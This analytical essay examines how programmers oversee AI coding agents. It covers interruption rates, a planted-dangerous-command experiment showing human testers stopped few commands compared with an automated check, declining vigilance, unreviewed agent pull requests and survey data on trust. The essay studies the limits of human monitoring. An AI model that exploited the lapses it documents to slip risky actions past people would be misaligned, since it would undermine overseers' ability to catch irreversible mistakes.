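Programmers seem to make most corrections after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. But they pushed back on the finished work, for instance by asking for a correction, after about 46% of prompts. People who had the agent write all of the code pushed back about as often, so they weren't simply accepting its output.

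This is good evidence that programmers supervise agents in ways that approval rates don't measure. It doesn't measure how often agents make errors, because users may push back after changing their minds and may overlook mistakes.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. But *SWE-chat* found that the agent asked in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. If *SWE-chat* is closer to what most users experience, they can't rely on the agent to tell them when it needs supervision.

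Correcting the agent afterwards works only if the mistake is reversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions takes about four that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to step in before those actions happen, and watching the agent is a poor way to do that if the action takes less than a second.

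People are also active for a smaller share of the longest turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest nine-tenths of turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this difference arises because activity is measured as a share of the turn's length. Someone who spends one minute giving instructions is active for half of a two-minute turn but only about 1% of a 90-minute one, even if they check the results equally carefully.

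### The approval experiment

When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, it published evidence that manual approval works badly. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which the company takes as a sign that many users aren't reading them.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show this by itself. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so people clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan may be easier to follow than a command, and people can reject one because they would prefer a different approach.

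To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic showed each of its 1,053 paid testers a prompt containing a dangerous command that it knew they should reject. The software changed only the text of the prompt, so the command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands (95% interval about 12–16%), while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline like the one Parasuraman and colleagues saw in the laboratory.

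The 5% figure probably comes from very few successes. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, the late group can have included at most about 300 testers, of whom about 15 stopped the command. That gives an interval of roughly 3–8%, still well below 17%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point.

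Tiredness during the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because the testers missed about five commands in six even early on. They may not have read the prompts, may not have recognised the danger or may not have cared. Asking each tester afterwards what the command would have done could have separated the first two explanations. People who didn't read the prompt might need fewer prompts, while people who read it and saw nothing wrong would need better explanations or more training.

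### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they had less reason than real programmers to look carefully, and they probably knew less about which files mattered.

The testers could also have been more careful than ordinary users because they knew that someone was evaluating them and may not have spent months approving harmless prompts from the same agent. Ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. Testers late in a session stopped a clearly dangerous command only slightly more often, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

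Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was about to remove most approval prompts and needed to show customers that this was safe. It reports that teams using the new mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Outside researchers don't seem to have repeated the experiment.

To match the automatic check, real users would have to stop dangerous commands about 6.5 times as often as the testers did. The test's low stakes probably don't explain a gap that large, so Anthropic's conclusion that its check beats approval by hand is likely to hold up in better experiments. The 13.6% is a much less reliable estimate of how often programmers would stop a dangerous command in their own work.

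Anthropic's two studies also describe its users differently. In February, the company described experienced users as actively monitoring the agent, and in August it described many users as clicking through prompts by reflex. Both could be true, since someone can ignore prompts and still check the finished code. Both descriptions also support asking for fewer approvals, which is a good reason to test monitoring as directly as approval was tested. Nobody seems to have planted a dangerous action while people watched an agent run, to see how many stopped it in time.

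### What programmers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. More of them used AI tools each year from 2023 to 2025, but fewer trusted the results in 2025 than in 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | about 83% |
| View AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | not given | 43% | 33% | question changed |
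| Distrust their accuracy | not given | 31% | 46% | question changed |

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the figures for use up to 2025. Tech.co's *Survey* gives those for trust and favourable views up to 2025, and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) gives those for distrust. The 83% is everyone except the 17.2% who use no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

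In 2026 Stack Overflow announced that trust had jumped from 31% to more than 87%. The rise is almost certainly due to the new answer options, which appear in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026):

| How respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
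| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines the first four rows. Someone who said in 2025 that they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The share with a favourable view rose by only two points, which is hard to reconcile with a near-tripling of trust.

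The people answering the survey may also have changed. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Many programmers now visit the site less because they ask an AI instead, so the survey may be losing some of the heaviest users of AI.

Use of coding agents can rise while trust in them falls, because a programmer with a deadline may use a tool they distrust. Some may have no choice because their employer expects it. Being able to change the output may be another reason. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its output, and programmers can edit and test everything an agent writes.

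People seem to use AI more for tasks where they can easily check the results. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that respondents who develop with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can reach customers. This looks like the specificity that Lee and See say calibrated trust should have, but employers may also forbid such use, and many programmers don't run live systems.

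Programmers' confidence in their own work also matters, as it did in Lee and Moray's experiments. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 60% of those with one or two years' experience considered AI's solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, which reports the survey, adds that 58% now had to spend more time reviewing AI's output, and 42% had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it.

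### Code that nobody else reviews

Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 82% said staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said reviewers understood only the code's general intent, and 11% said reviewers mainly checked whether it ran and passed the automatic tests. Only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as code written by people.

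Public records suggest less checking than the 82% implies. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests that projects accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026. All came from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten "stars" (bookmarks by other users). Of these pull requests, 44.3% had no human reviewer on record.

| Agent | Had a human reviewer | Median time to acceptance |
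|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so a pull request in a programmer's own name can count as having "no human reviewer" even if that programmer read every line of the agent's code. This may explain some of the differences between agents, because some agents open pull requests under their own names and others use the programmer's account. The samples are also small, averaging 38 pull requests per agent, so each percentage has a margin of error of around 15 points.

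The figure also lacks a human benchmark. Many public projects have a single maintainer, with nobody else to review any code. To tell whether people review agents' code less than each other's, Amplifying would need the review rate for human-written changes in the same repositories. The records also don't cover private code, for which companies may have stricter rules.

Review by another agent can fill some of the gap, and 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their companies had agents check code that the same systems wrote. Such review adds little if the reviewing agent misses the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

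### Fewer errors or less patience

The main evidence that programmers rely on agents more because agents have improved comes from Anthropic's figures on its own staff, whose interventions per session fell by 39%. If the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from 30% to 60%, for example, failures fell from 70% to 40%, a 43% drop that is close to the drop in interventions. But Anthropic hasn't published the two success rates, and doubling from 20% to 40% would cut failures by only 25%. METR's time horizons also grew quickly over this period, so agents almost certainly failed less often on tasks of a given length.

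Anthropic has evidence that improvement is not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps the company would expect at each new model's release if only the model's ability mattered. This suggests that users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so this measure also depends on who is using the tool.

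Tedium clearly matters too. By June 2026, half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and their share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some may have concluded that the agent was safe, while others may have noticed that they no longer read the prompts. Someone who stops only 5% of dangerous commands loses very little protection by turning the prompts off, so recorded reliance on the agent could rise sharply with almost no change in how much people actually check.

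If people catch so few dangerous commands, safety depends mainly on how often the agent attempts one. Suppose a new model attempts half as many, while the share that its users stop falls from 17% to 5%. The number that get through still drops by 43%. In the earlier example, a supervisor who started out catching 80% of a system's misses relaxed enough to cancel out an improvement in the system. Programmers who approve commands by hand catch too few dangerous ones to begin with for relaxing to have that large an effect.

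The possible explanations lead to different predictions, and Anthropic could test most of them with data it already has.

| Why automatic approval increased | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Agents make fewer errors | The same people switch soon after a better model arrives, and switch back after a serious error |
| Approving is tedious | People switch after a certain number of prompts, whichever model they use |
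| Cautious users leave | Few individuals ever switch |
| Users discover the setting | Most people switch once, early on, and stay there |

An experiment would be more convincing, because users gain experience at the same time as models improve. With users' consent, a company could give a random half of them a better model and, within each half, show some people many approval prompts and others few, without telling anyone which group they were in. If people with the better model turned off approval sooner, they would be responding to its lower error rate. If people who saw more prompts turned it off sooner, tedium would be part of the reason.

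Employers could measure vigilance by occasionally planting a harmless mistake in real work and recording whether anyone noticed. If they planted about 100 mistakes when a team started using an agent and another 100 a year later, they would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the share noticed from 17% to 5%. They would also need to know how often the agent makes real mistakes, and few seem to track this. In LeadDev's survey, 30% said their companies tracked how much AI processing they used, but only 22% said they tracked defects found after release.
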